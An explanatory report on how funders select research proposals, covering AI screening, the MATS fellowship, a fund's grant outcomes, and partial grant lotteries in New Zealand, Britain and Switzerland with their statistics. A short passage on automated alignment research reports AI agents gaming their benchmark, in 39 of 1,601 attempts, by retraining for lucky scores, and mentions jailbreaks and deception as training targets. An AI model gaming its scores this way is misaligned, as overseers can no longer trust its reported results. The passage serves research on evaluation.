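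The first version would approve about 930 plans if applied to the whole set, and 63% of those would be sound, only slightly more than the 58% in the set itself. The stricter version would approve about 320, of which 72% would be sound, but it would reject about 400 sound plans. A funder could therefore change its decision on most applications by rewording one instruction.

These 12 models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the most capable. Newer models may screen better, but they still fall short on other open-ended research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, none of six models met the group's standard for its employees.

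For now, AI models are better suited to checking eligibility and flagging possible flaws than to making final rejections. A funder that lets them reject applications could have people read a random sample of the rejected ones to see whether the models are missing good proposals. NIH cannot learn this from the grants it funds.

### What a fellowship learned about its own selection

MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, already screens applicants this way. About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in its summer 2026 programme. A language model removed those who clearly fell short, and models then scored the rest on research skills, technical ability and soft skills. People made the final choice. Applicants who got through the screening applied to particular mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted.

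Many mentors also asked for a test of "research taste", in which applicants assess an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines the results for 393 people. In pairs of one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they did not, the ranked applicant scored higher on the test about 63% of the time. The combined score from the earlier AI review did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost unrelated, so together they should predict rankings better than either alone.

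The test categories were more informative at the extremes, much as in grant review. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. In the two middle categories, they ranked 28% and 21%.

The analysis covers only applicants who had passed the earlier stages and whose mentors used the test, and these applicants already had better scores. Mentors also seem to have seen the test results, which may have influenced the rankings the test appears to predict. Most importantly, a mentor's ranking is itself a forecast, so MATS would have to follow the fellows' research for some years to learn whether either score identifies good researchers.

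MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the best category's 64.4. Mentors ranked only three of them. A funder judging written proposals would have counted these applicants among its strongest candidates if it could not detect the AI misuse.

### How one fund's early grants turned out

Few people have checked what became of grants in this field. An early exception is Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which looks back at two rounds of a fund that supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks. For the second round, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) announcement says that the fund's managers combined independent votes with discussion. At least two years after the grants, Sempere searched online for what the recipients had done and sorted 23 grants by how they compared with expectations:

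| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with unknown outcomes did too, the figure would be 74%. The uncertainty is greater by value, since those six received more than a third of the money. When Sempere followed up on some grants with no visible results, he found that the recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

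These were one person's quick judgments, and he left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Some of the grants also funded things other than research. One kept a community centre in Moscow open, and another paid for Robert Miles's videos about alignment, whose average audience rose from about 20,000 to 107,000.

Even an accurate success rate would not show whether the managers had chosen well. Sempere found the rate disappointing at first, but noted that it might reflect the right amount of risk. If payoffs are heavy-tailed, a fund with four failures and one enormous success can do more good than a fund with five modest successes. Counting grants by category misses this because it doesn't measure the size of each success. Like the NIH studies, the review leaves out rejected applicants, so it can't show whether the managers did better than a lottery would have.

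Recipients who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better, which suggests that track record predicts results, at least for small grants to individuals. A funder that relies on track record will mostly support people who could afford to start without funding.

### When trying an idea can replace judging it

Reviewers are necessary because trying every idea usually costs too much, though for some alignment problems it no longer does. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery of users and complying with "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

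Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model starts at 0.6 out of 1 and reaches 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of several benchmarks. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method could not score well by fixing one kind of deception and ignoring another. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

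On all ten problems, the best-scoring method also reduced the bad behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, each with a published paper on one of the problems, for their own ideas. They tested the resulting 30 ideas, which covered seven problems, in the same way. On each problem, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. On three, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. The researchers had thought these ideas were promising, so even experts could not easily foresee what would work.

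The comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. In a second comparison without this imbalance, the team started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and 30 from the agents' own. The two groups did about equally well, so for these problems it hardly mattered who chose the starting point.

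It would make little sense to pay a panel to predict which idea will win when a funder could have about 150 ideas tested for roughly the price of one expert idea. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost at most $960, plus the computing power for training, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

AI models are also good at choosing experiments when they can see the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems with measurable scores and limited computing power. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the experts' computing power to reach the same score. In Baig's study, the models had to judge ideas without seeing any results.

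Testing can replace review only if the score measures what the funder cares about. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model to get a lucky score. A funder that paid people by benchmark score would give them a similar incentive to cheat.

Many of the most important alignment questions also have no such score. Researchers have no accepted benchmark for whether people can supervise an AI system on work they can't check themselves, or for finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. Detecting deception in general requires judging what a model believes and intends. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them, and others may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which makes each trial slow and expensive.

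Funders could pay people to build good tests, which would leave fewer such questions and make later funding decisions easier. But if they supported only work whose progress they could measure, they would neglect the questions nobody knows how to build a test for. A fair trial of a long-term theory programme or a new research organisation may take years and millions of dollars, so a funder has to decide whether to fund it before seeing any results.

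## New Zealand's Explorer Grants: a lottery among all proposals that pass a test

A funder that doubts its reviewers' rankings can award grants by lottery instead. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which pay for early work on unusual ideas in health research. It was the first major government funder to award research money this way. Each grant is worth up to NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000 in 2020) over two years, and the scheme accounts for about 2% of the Council's spending.

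### How the draw works

Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, describe the procedure in its first seven years:

1. Researchers send in six pages about their idea, without naming themselves.
2. Three assessors in the relevant field each vote yes or no on whether the idea is potentially transformative and viable. A transformative idea could radically change what people know or open a new path, and is not the next step in existing work. A viable one has a workable method and a suitable place to carry it out.
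3. Proposals with at least two yes votes enter the pool, and the Council rejects the rest.
4. Staff list the pool in a spreadsheet, give each proposal a random number, and fund from the smallest number upwards until the money runs out.

Assessors give no scores, so a proposal that barely passes has the same chance as one that all three admire.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (November 2025) simplified the assessment. In the preceding rounds, a proposal went straight into the pool only if the assessors approved it unanimously, and a committee met online to discuss some of the others. Now two votes out of three are enough, there is no meeting, and applicants get no feedback. Assessors also judge whether the work is likely to advance Māori health, a third question that the Council had added in an earlier round. For the first time, winners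 may spend the money on salaries.

The same guidelines narrowed what researchers can propose. The Council will withdraw proposals for basic research on biological mechanisms unless applicants show how the work could improve health, and it gives priority to work with benefits for healthcare or a path to commercial use. It also considers government priorities when it approves the final list. These conditions fit poorly with a scheme for ideas whose consequences are hard to foresee.

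The 2026 round still used the draw. The University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* lists seven winning projects at the university, together worth just over NZ$1 million. One team will study whether immune cells called mast cells drive endometriosis. Another wants pharmacists to start patients on drugs that prevent HIV.

### Who did the selecting

Liu and colleagues' figures for 2013 to 2019 show how much the draw decided:

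| Year | Applications | Rejected by panels | Passed but lost the draw | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 |

The panels rejected 78% of applications. The Council funded 56 of the 86 that passed. In 2016 and 2018 it could afford every proposal that passed, so the random numbers didn't affect which ones got money.

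This limits the harm the draw could have done. If a pool holds *N* proposals and there is money for *k*, a random draw will on average fund *k*(*N* − *k*)/*N* proposals that a perfect ranking would have left out. In 2019 that was 15 × 9/24, or between five and six. Over all seven years, the expected total is about 13 of the 56 awards, and the maximum possible is 19.

The draw also did little about luck in the choice of assessors. Suppose each assessor has a chance *p* of voting yes on a proposal, independently of the others. The proposal then gets at least two votes with probability

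3*p*² − 2*p*³

If every application had a 30% chance of approval from every assessor, 22% would pass, the share that did. Panels that voted at random could therefore have produced the same totals as panels with excellent judgment. The Council would have to compare the individual votes to find out which kind its panels were closer to.

If an alignment funder copied the scheme, reviewers would probably do most of the selecting there too. At grantmaking.ai, a lottery among the proposals that reviewers endorsed would have included only 16% of the applications.

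### What applicants thought of it

The Council surveyed 325 applicants, and 126 replied. Of these, 63% found a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not. Respondents split almost evenly on using lotteries for other kinds of grant, with 40% in favour and 37% against. Ten people suggested funding outstanding proposals directly and drawing lots among the rest.

Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, who already knew their results, 18 of 23 winners found the lottery acceptable, compared with 21 of the 48 whom the panels had turned down. Only five people who had lost the draw replied. Three of them found it acceptable for Explorer Grants, and none wanted it used more widely.

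Winners were also much more likely to reply (61%) than applicants the panels had rejected (24%). Weighting the replies to correct for this puts support among the 2013–2018 applicants at about 50%. The 2019 applicants, who replied before hearing their results, were more favourable, with 37 of 50 accepting the lottery. Some may have changed their minds when the results came a few months later.

The answers about workload were less encouraging for advocates of lotteries. Three quarters of respondents said the draw made no difference to the time they spent on the application, and only 16% said they spent less. The median application took ten days. As Liu and colleagues point out, applicants still had to convince a panel before they could enter the draw.

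The survey did not cover the assessors, who may have saved more time. Liu and colleagues mention an Australian trial in which two panels sorted proposals into "should fund", "could fund" and "should not fund" instead of ranking them. Almost all the panel members thought this was a great improvement.

### What the money achieved

The draw randomly divided researchers who had passed the same panels into winners and losers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 of them for an average of 3.8 years in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They calculated rate ratios by dividing the winners' rate of output by the losers', so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

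| Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

The intervals are too wide to support firm conclusions. Winning might have cut a researcher's publications by a third, raised them by 39%, or done anything in between. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, called the results inconclusive in a summary by HERC, Oxford's health economics research centre, and described the study as a proof of concept.

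A small effect would not be surprising, because the grants were modest and losers could look for money elsewhere. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for British awards, without randomisation, and also found no clear difference in publications or citations, although the winners later raised more research income.

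Barnett's experiment tests whether receiving the money helped, but not whether a lottery chooses projects as well as reviewers do, because both the winners and the losers were picked at random. To compare the two methods, a funder would have to let reviewers choose some grants from a pool, draw others at random, and then compare what the two sets of funded projects achieved.

The Council could more easily learn something about its assessors by checking whether, among proposals that won the draw, those with three yes votes did better than those with two. Since the votes had no influence on which of these proposals got money, the comparison would avoid one of the problems with NIH's records.

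### How large a proper test would have to be

To compare two ways of choosing grants, a funder needs roughly this many funded projects for each method:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 1.28)² × (σ/*d*)² ≈ 21 × (σ/*d*)²

*d* is the difference in average results that the funder wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of results across projects. The numbers 1.96 and 1.28 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference.

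Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, estimated how long a trial comparing two selection methods would take in a British health research programme. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations would require 132 funded projects for each method, or 1,320 applications in total if one in five succeeds. A funder with 180 suitable applications a year would take 7.3 years just to award the grants, and would learn the effect on patients in about year 17 at the earliest.

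A difference of 0.4 standard deviations is large for research. When a few projects earn most of the citations, the standard deviation is very large, and the same improvement in the average is much harder to detect. Among the NIH grants discussed earlier, choosing by score instead of by lottery would have gained about 48 citations per grant, but the standard deviation was 574. Detecting that gain would take about 3,000 grants per method, or 6,000 in total. The Explorer scheme made eight awards a year between 2013 and 2019, and at that rate it would need about 750 years.

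Explorer Grants are meant to produce breakthroughs, which are even harder to study because they are so rare. If one researcher in a hundred makes a breakthrough, a group of 88 has a 41% chance of producing none. Barnett's experiment was far too small to detect a change in the rate of breakthroughs.

### The British Academy's larger draw

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has run a bigger lottery since 2022, for research grants of up to £10,000. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and grants are awarded at random among those that pass. About 60% pass, compared with 22% in New Zealand, so more of the selection is random. In the 2025–26 round, the academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications.

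A round of the British Academy's partially randomised scheme now attracts over 1,100 applications, up from about 600, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programmes that had no lottery. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery, with the largest proportional rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

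The academy's figures suggest that the mix of winners changed mainly because the mix of applicants did. Asian and Asian British researchers' share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. If their share of awards had grown in proportion to their share of applications, it would have reached about 16%. This fits an earlier analysis of rounds before the lottery, reported in Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky-dip for research funding*, which found that drawing lots among the same applicants would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or region.

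Interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* make it more plausible that the draw itself had an effect, because non-white researchers' share of winners rose more (from 19% to 34%) than their share of applicants (from 25% to 35%). Neither set of figures shows whether the funded research got better or worse. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the first grants had not had time to produce results.

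### The argument that reviewers cannot rank the best proposals

Fang and Casadevall (2016) set out the best-known case for partial lotteries in *Research Funding*. Their first premise is that reviewers cannot tell which good proposals will achieve the most, so ranking them is wasted work.

As the NIH records showed, however, scores that predict individual results badly can still improve the average result. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, found the same with machine-learning papers. The conference ICLR publishes its reviews of rejected papers, many of which later appear elsewhere, so Wang could compare the reviews of 10,625 rejected papers with their later citations. If ICLR had accepted 10% more papers each year, the rejected papers with the best average scores would have ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in their year's citations, on average, than papers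 drawn at random from all the rejections. With only 1% more places, the advantage would have been 10.7 points.

Wang's draw included papers that a screening stage would have removed, so it understates how well a partial lottery would do. The reviewers also saw finished papers, which are easier to judge than plans, and Wang could trace citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers. The result is about averages and doesn't show whether scores identify the rare paper that changes a field.

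Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that a funder who can attach probabilities to every outcome never needs a lottery to get the best expected result. A lottery's expected value is an average of the expected values of the selections it might make, so at least one of those selections does as well or better.

Suppose a funder can fund one of two proposals and cannot estimate how likely each is to be the better one. If it picks one itself, it may pick the worse, whereas a coin toss gives it an even chance of getting the better one, whichever that is. Goldberg and colleagues show that a funder who wants to do as well as possible in the worst case should randomise for this reason. Alignment funders may often be unable to estimate these probabilities, since their reviewers disagree about what future AI systems will be like.

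This justifies a draw only among proposals that the funder can't tell apart. In a pool like New Zealand's, a proposal that barely passed can beat one that everybody thought was clearly better. The Swiss National Science Foundation avoids this by drawing lots only near its funding line.

In *Should we fund research randomly?*, Bedessem (2020) criticises lotteries on epistemological grounds as an alternative to peer review. Even if reviewers predict badly, a lottery may not be the remedy. A funder could instead collect better information, for example by asking for a small pilot study or using more reviewers.

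Fang and Casadevall also compare a lottery to an index fund, which buys the whole stock market because few professional investors consistently beat it. The comparison is weak because proposals have no market price. Share prices reflect the judgments of everyone who trades, so an investor who picks at random still pays roughly what each share is worth, but a bad proposal costs as much to fund as a good one.

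### The argument that chance is fairer

Fang and Casadevall's second premise is that reviewers are biased. They cite an estimate that bias affected about a quarter of NIH's funding decisions, and they argue that bias matters more as money gets tighter, because one hostile reviewer can then be enough to get a proposal rejected. A random draw gives every proposal in it the same chance, regardless of reviewers' preferences.

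But bias can still affect the screening stage, where most applicants in New Zealand fail. Hiding applicants' names addresses bias more directly, and 89% of the survey's respondents approved of doing so. A funder that wanted a lottery to reduce bias substantially would have to let many more proposals into it, as the British Academy does, and accept that some would be weaker.

Lotteries may be hard to defend in public even when they are fair. In *Funding by Lottery*, Barnett (2016) says they are rare because agency staff and politicians find them unpalatable. A private foundation answers to fewer people, but its donors may also want to know why it chose one project over another.

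### The argument that chance protects unusual ideas

Fang and Casadevall argue that when money is short, reviewers favour safe projects and applicants learn to propose them. Since nobody can foresee the greatest discoveries, they suggest spreading money as widely as possible. Wang notes that Shahar Avin has also made a detailed case that randomisation protects unconventional work.

A partial lottery protects an unusual idea only if the idea passes the screening. By the formula above, a proposal that 80% of assessors would support passes New Zealand's test 90% of the time, while one that 20% would support passes about 10% of the time. Majority voting therefore puts divisive ideas at a greater disadvantage than a single assessor would. If one yes vote out of three were enough, the second proposal would pass 49% of the time.

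Whether a funder should relax the rule depends on whether lone supporters tend to be right. Wang tested this by ranking the rejected papers by how far the highest score exceeded the second highest, after allowing for the average. This did no better than a lottery, as the selected papers came out 1.1 percentile points lower, with an interval from 3.6 lower to 1.0 higher. One reviewer's enthusiasm therefore seems to add little to the average score as a predictor of typical success. Wang did not measure rare, very large successes, so the test does not settle the question for an alignment funder that cares mainly about those.

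### The argument that competition wastes effort

The last premise concerns applicants' time. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) modelled grant competitions as contests in which people spend effort to improve their chance of a prize. Stafford and colleagues cite them for the view that the research time lost justifies a major overhaul, including partial lotteries.

A simple textbook contest shows why the cost can be high. Suppose *n* researchers compete for one grant worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. A researcher who spends *x* while the others together spend *y* expects to gain

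*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

Each researcher adds effort until another dollar's worth of work raises the expected prize by only a dollar. If *n* identical researchers compete for a grant worth *V*, each puts in work worth *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², for a total of *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. New Zealand had about seven applications per award. Seven researchers competing for a $150,000 grant would each put in about $18,000 worth of time, or $129,000 in total, which would use up most of the grant's value to them. In a lottery, polish beyond the pass mark doesn't improve a proposal's chances, so applicants should stop there.

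Most Explorer applicants did not spend less time on their applications, because they still had to compete to pass the panel. At the British Academy, about 70% more people apply than before it introduced a lottery, so each application would have to take 41% less time to keep the total time spent applying the same.

Some of the effort that goes into proposals may also be useful. Myers (2022), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, surveyed American professors and analysed the answers of 2,640 who expected to spend time raising money, on average seven hours a week. With expected funding held constant, those who planned to spend more time raising money did not plan to do significantly less research. Myers suggests that writing proposals improves the ideas in them. He also cites a survey in which scientists said that 38% of the time they spent preparing proposals contributed directly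 to their scholarship. However, the professors were predicting how they would spend their time, and only 3% of those invited completed the survey.

If preparation improves ideas, a lottery that discouraged it would do harm. *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* presents the risk that applicants would develop their projects less thoroughly as a convincing objection to lotteries. The Explorer survey gives little support to either this objection or the hope that a lottery would save time.

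A funder can save much more time by holding the draw first. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) examines a German programme for innovation in university teaching that does this. In 2024, the programme received 5,792 eligible outlines of up to 1,500 characters. It drew 500 at random, invited full proposals from those applicants, and had reviewers choose 152 of the 461 that arrived. An outline took applicants and their collaborators about 11 hours, and a full proposal about 72. Luebber and colleagues estimate the total cost at €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. Applicants were almost evenly divided over which system they preferred.

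To make this saving, the programme discarded 91% of the outlines without assessing their merit. That may be worthwhile when projects differ little in value, but when a few are worth more than all the others together, the most valuable one still had only a 9% chance of reaching a reviewer.

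## The Swiss National Science Foundation: drawing lots only near the funding line

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, leaves less to chance than New Zealand's Explorer Grants. Its panels score and rank proposals, and it draws lots only among those at the funding line that the panels' scores cannot separate. According to the SNSF's *Annual report 2025*, it could approve only 30% of applications to Project Funding, its largest scheme. With so little money, the funding line often runs through a group of similarly rated proposals, and the SNSF has to decide which of them to include in the draw.

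### Why averages cannot settle close calls

Many funders rank proposals by their average score. Suppose ten panel members use a six-point scale, and the random error in each member's score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The difference between two proposals' averages then has a standard error of

0.7 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.31

Two proposals' average scores would have to differ by about 0.6 points before the funder could be 95% confident that the gap was not due to chance. Neighbours in a ranking are usually much closer than that. To separate averages 0.2 points apart with the same confidence, the panel would need about 94 members. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier estimate that detecting small differences takes 100 or more reviewers.

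A proposal's average score also depends on who votes. Suppose nine members give a proposal a 5 and the strictest member would give it a 3.5. Its average is 4.85 if everyone votes, but 5 if the strictest member has a conflict of interest and doesn't vote. Near the funding line, that difference can decide whether the proposal is funded.

### How the Swiss method works

Heyard and her co-authors, three of whom had roles at the SNSF, developed a statistical model that allows for both problems. It treats each score as a sum:

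*y*ᵢⱼ = *ȳ* + *θ*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

- *y*ᵢⱼ is the score that panel member *j* gives proposal *i*, and *ȳ* is the average of all scores.
- *θ*ᵢ is the proposal effect, meaning how much better or worse the proposal is than average.
- *λ*ᵢⱼ is the assessor effect. It varies around the member's usual strictness or generosity, which the model estimates from all of that member's scores.
- *ε*ᵢⱼ is random noise.

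The model assumes that each of the last three terms follows a bell curve. If a member usually scores a point lower than the others, a 4 from that member counts nearly as much as a 5 from someone else.

The scores do not reveal the proposal effects exactly, but they make some values more plausible than others. A computer generates thousands of plausible sets of proposal effects and ranks the proposals in each set. The funder then proceeds as follows:

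1. It averages each proposal's rank over all the sets. This average is the proposal's expected rank.
2. It orders the proposals by expected rank. If there is money for seven, it places a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the seventh.
3. For each proposal, it finds the range containing the middle half of the simulated ranks, called the 50% credible interval.
4. It funds proposals whose whole interval is on the better side of the line and rejects those whose whole interval is on the worse side. Proposals whose interval crosses the line enter a draw for the remaining money. If the money covers all of them, there is no draw.

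The expected rank can also be written as

ERᵢ = 1 + Σ Pr(*θ*ᵢ ≤ *θ*ₖ)

where the sum runs over every other proposal *k*. In words, it is one plus the probabilities that each of the others is at least as good. Suppose proposal A is better than B with probability 0.9 and better than C with probability 0.95, while B is better than C with probability only 0.6. The expected ranks are

A: 1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 1.15

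B: 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.3

C: 1 + 0.95 + 0.6 = 2.55

An ordinary ranking would place the three first, second and third, as if they were equally far apart. The expected ranks show that A is well ahead and that B and C are nearly tied.

Heyard and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated panels, each with ten members and 50 proposals whose true order was known. Ranking by averages put proposals about 2.1 places from their true rank, and the simple version of the model above reduced this to about 1.9. Because the improvement is small, the method is mainly useful for identifying which proposals are too close to rank reliably.

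### What the method recommended for real proposals

Heyard and colleagues applied it to the scores from a February 2020 call for fellowships that let recent doctoral graduates spend two years abroad. Referees had already identified the strongest and weakest proposals, and five panels discussed the 79 in between.

| Panel | Discussed | Money for | Fund | Draw | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 11 | 4 | 4 | none | 7 |
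| Social sciences | 18 | 7 | 7 | none | 11 |
| Biology | 18 | 8 | 8 | none | 10 |
| Medicine | 14 | 7 | 5 | 2 from 4 | 5 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 18 | 6 | 4 | 2 from 4 | 10 |

These recommendations are simulated, as *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues) makes clear. The panels themselves had agreed on their funding lines, with or without a lottery.

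In medicine, the proposals ranked sixth to ninth would have entered a draw for two fellowships. A plain ranking would have given them to the sixth and seventh, while a draw would, on average, give one to the eighth or ninth. In biology and the humanities, the intervals left a clear enough gap at the funding line that no draw was needed.

The second test used 353 proposals for larger project grants in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering. Four nine-member panels had each scored about a quarter of them, so Heyard and colleagues added a term for differences in how generously the panels scored. These differences turned out to be tiny. There was money for 106 proposals. The method again identified a cluster of proposals near the funding line that could be entered in a draw.

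Panel members agreed far more about the project grants than about the fellowships. The reliability of one member's vote was between 0.82 and 0.85 for the project grants and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the fellowships. The difference is partly due to range restriction, since the fellowship panels scored only the middle group.

### From pilot to standard practice

The SNSF first tried drawing lots between 2018 and 2020, in the same fellowship scheme. In 2021 it allowed it in all its schemes. According to the SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, the first draw for project grants, in March 2021, affected 9 of 278 proposals, or about 3%.

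To draw lots, staff write each proposal's number on a piece of paper and seal it in an opaque capsule. Someone then picks the capsules one by one from a clear bowl while a camera records the draw. The SNSF tells applicants when chance decided their case, so those who lose the draw learn that they came close. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that random decisions must be transparent and credible.

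In 2022 the SNSF adopted the Bayesian ranking in most of its schemes, along with a nine-point scale and private electronic voting. *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), written for the SNSF by the consultancies CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic, covers 55 panels. Lots decided the outcome for 6% of all proposals and 8% of those that panels discussed. About 60% of the proposals in the draws were funded.

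Panels varied widely around these averages. Thirteen of the 55 held no draw, while in three panels 26–29% of the discussed proposals entered one. Some panel members told interviewers that 5–10% would be suitable but that the true figure was 25–33%. Their estimate was too high for the average, though a few panels came close to it.

The consultancies also compared the Bayesian results with a ranking by average scores. Almost no proposal moved from certain funding to certain rejection, or the reverse, and most of the few apparent cases arose because a foreign partner agency had rejected the project. The model mainly affected how many proposals entered a draw, raising the share of discussed proposals from 1.3%, when only exact ties at the funding line qualified, to 8.2%.

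### How much depends on the 50% interval

Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval "a political choice", made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. It is a low standard of certainty, because a proposal whose interval ends just on the better side of the line still has, under the model, nearly a one in four chance of belonging on the other side. With a 95% interval, that chance would be at most 2.5%, but many more proposals would enter the draw.

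How many more depends on the reliability of the average score, *R*. If *τ* is the standard deviation of true quality across proposals, the uncertainty that remains about one proposal after scoring has a standard deviation of

*τ*√(1 − *R*)

A 50% interval extends 0.67 of these standard deviations to either side, and a 95% interval extends 1.96. The next table shows what share of proposals would enter the draw if the funder could pay for 30% of them and quality and errors both followed bell curves.

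| Who scores the proposals | Reliability of the average | In the draw, 50% interval | In the draw, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three NIH reviewers, strong proposals only | 0.20 | 79% | nearly 100% |
| Twelve NIH reviewers, strong proposals only | 0.50 | 46% | 93% |
| Nine Swiss panel members, all proposals | 0.98 | 7% | 19% |

The last row fits the Swiss case, where 6% of the discussed project proposals in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering entered a draw.

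Alignment reviewers would probably be closer to the first row, since those in the *TASTE* study agreed about as little as NIH reviewers judging strong proposals. If an alignment funder collected three independent scores for each proposal and used the Swiss rule, about four fifths of its shortlist would enter the draw, making the process much more like New Zealand's lottery than Switzerland's.

Panel members can also change the size of a draw by how they score. The SNSF's *Guidelines for reviewers and referees* (2025) tell them to start from 5 and move up or down, but 55% of the votes that the consultancies examined were 7, 8 or 9. In one fellowship panel, 57% of proposals had averages within half a point of the funding line, and 29% entered the draw. In one project panel, those figures were 12% and 1%. Scores may bunch because the proposals really are similar, especially after referees have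 removed the best and the worst, or because members are reluctant to give low marks. One member told interviewers that low scores seemed offensive after all the work applicants had done.

### Errors that a whole panel shares

The Swiss project panels are less reliable than their very high estimated reliability suggests. Members vote privately, but only after they have read two referees' recommendations and discussed the proposal together. If a referee misunderstands the method and convinces the others, all nine votes contain the same mistake, but the model counts them as nine separate pieces of evidence.

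Suppose again that ten members each have a random error of 0.7 points. Averaging reduces it to 0.7/√10, or about 0.22. Now suppose the discussion also gives everyone a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging does nothing to reduce that, so the total error is

√(0.22² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.37

The intervals should therefore be about 1.7 times as wide as the model makes them, and the draw should be larger.

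Shared errors seem to be large. The staged NIH panels reached different verdicts after discussion, and Heyard and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which two panels discussed the same proposals and their agreement was only 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The Swiss model cannot detect this kind of disagreement when only one panel sees each proposal. A funder could measure it by sending a sample of proposals to a second panel, then widen the intervals to match.

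The simple version of the model also doesn't account for how much panel members disagree about a particular proposal. It estimates one level of noise for all proposals, so a proposal scored 2 by half the panel and 6 by the other half gets the same interval as one scored 4 by every member. Heyard and colleagues describe a more elaborate version in which the noise can differ between proposals, but recommend the simple one because it performed nearly as well in their simulations. An alignment funder has more reason to use the elaborate version, since split scores may reflect its reviewers' different expectations about future AI.

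### Sharp edges, and two ways to avoid them

Every proposal in a Swiss draw has the same chance of funding, while a proposal just outside the draw is either rejected or funded outright. In the medical fellowship example, four proposals would have competed for two places. If one panel member had scored the tenth-ranked proposal slightly higher, its interval might have touched the line, raising its chance from zero to 40% and lowering the other four proposals' chances from 50% to 40%. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, searched real scores from the SNSF and two machine-learning conferences for the most disruptive changes of this kind, and found that moving one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

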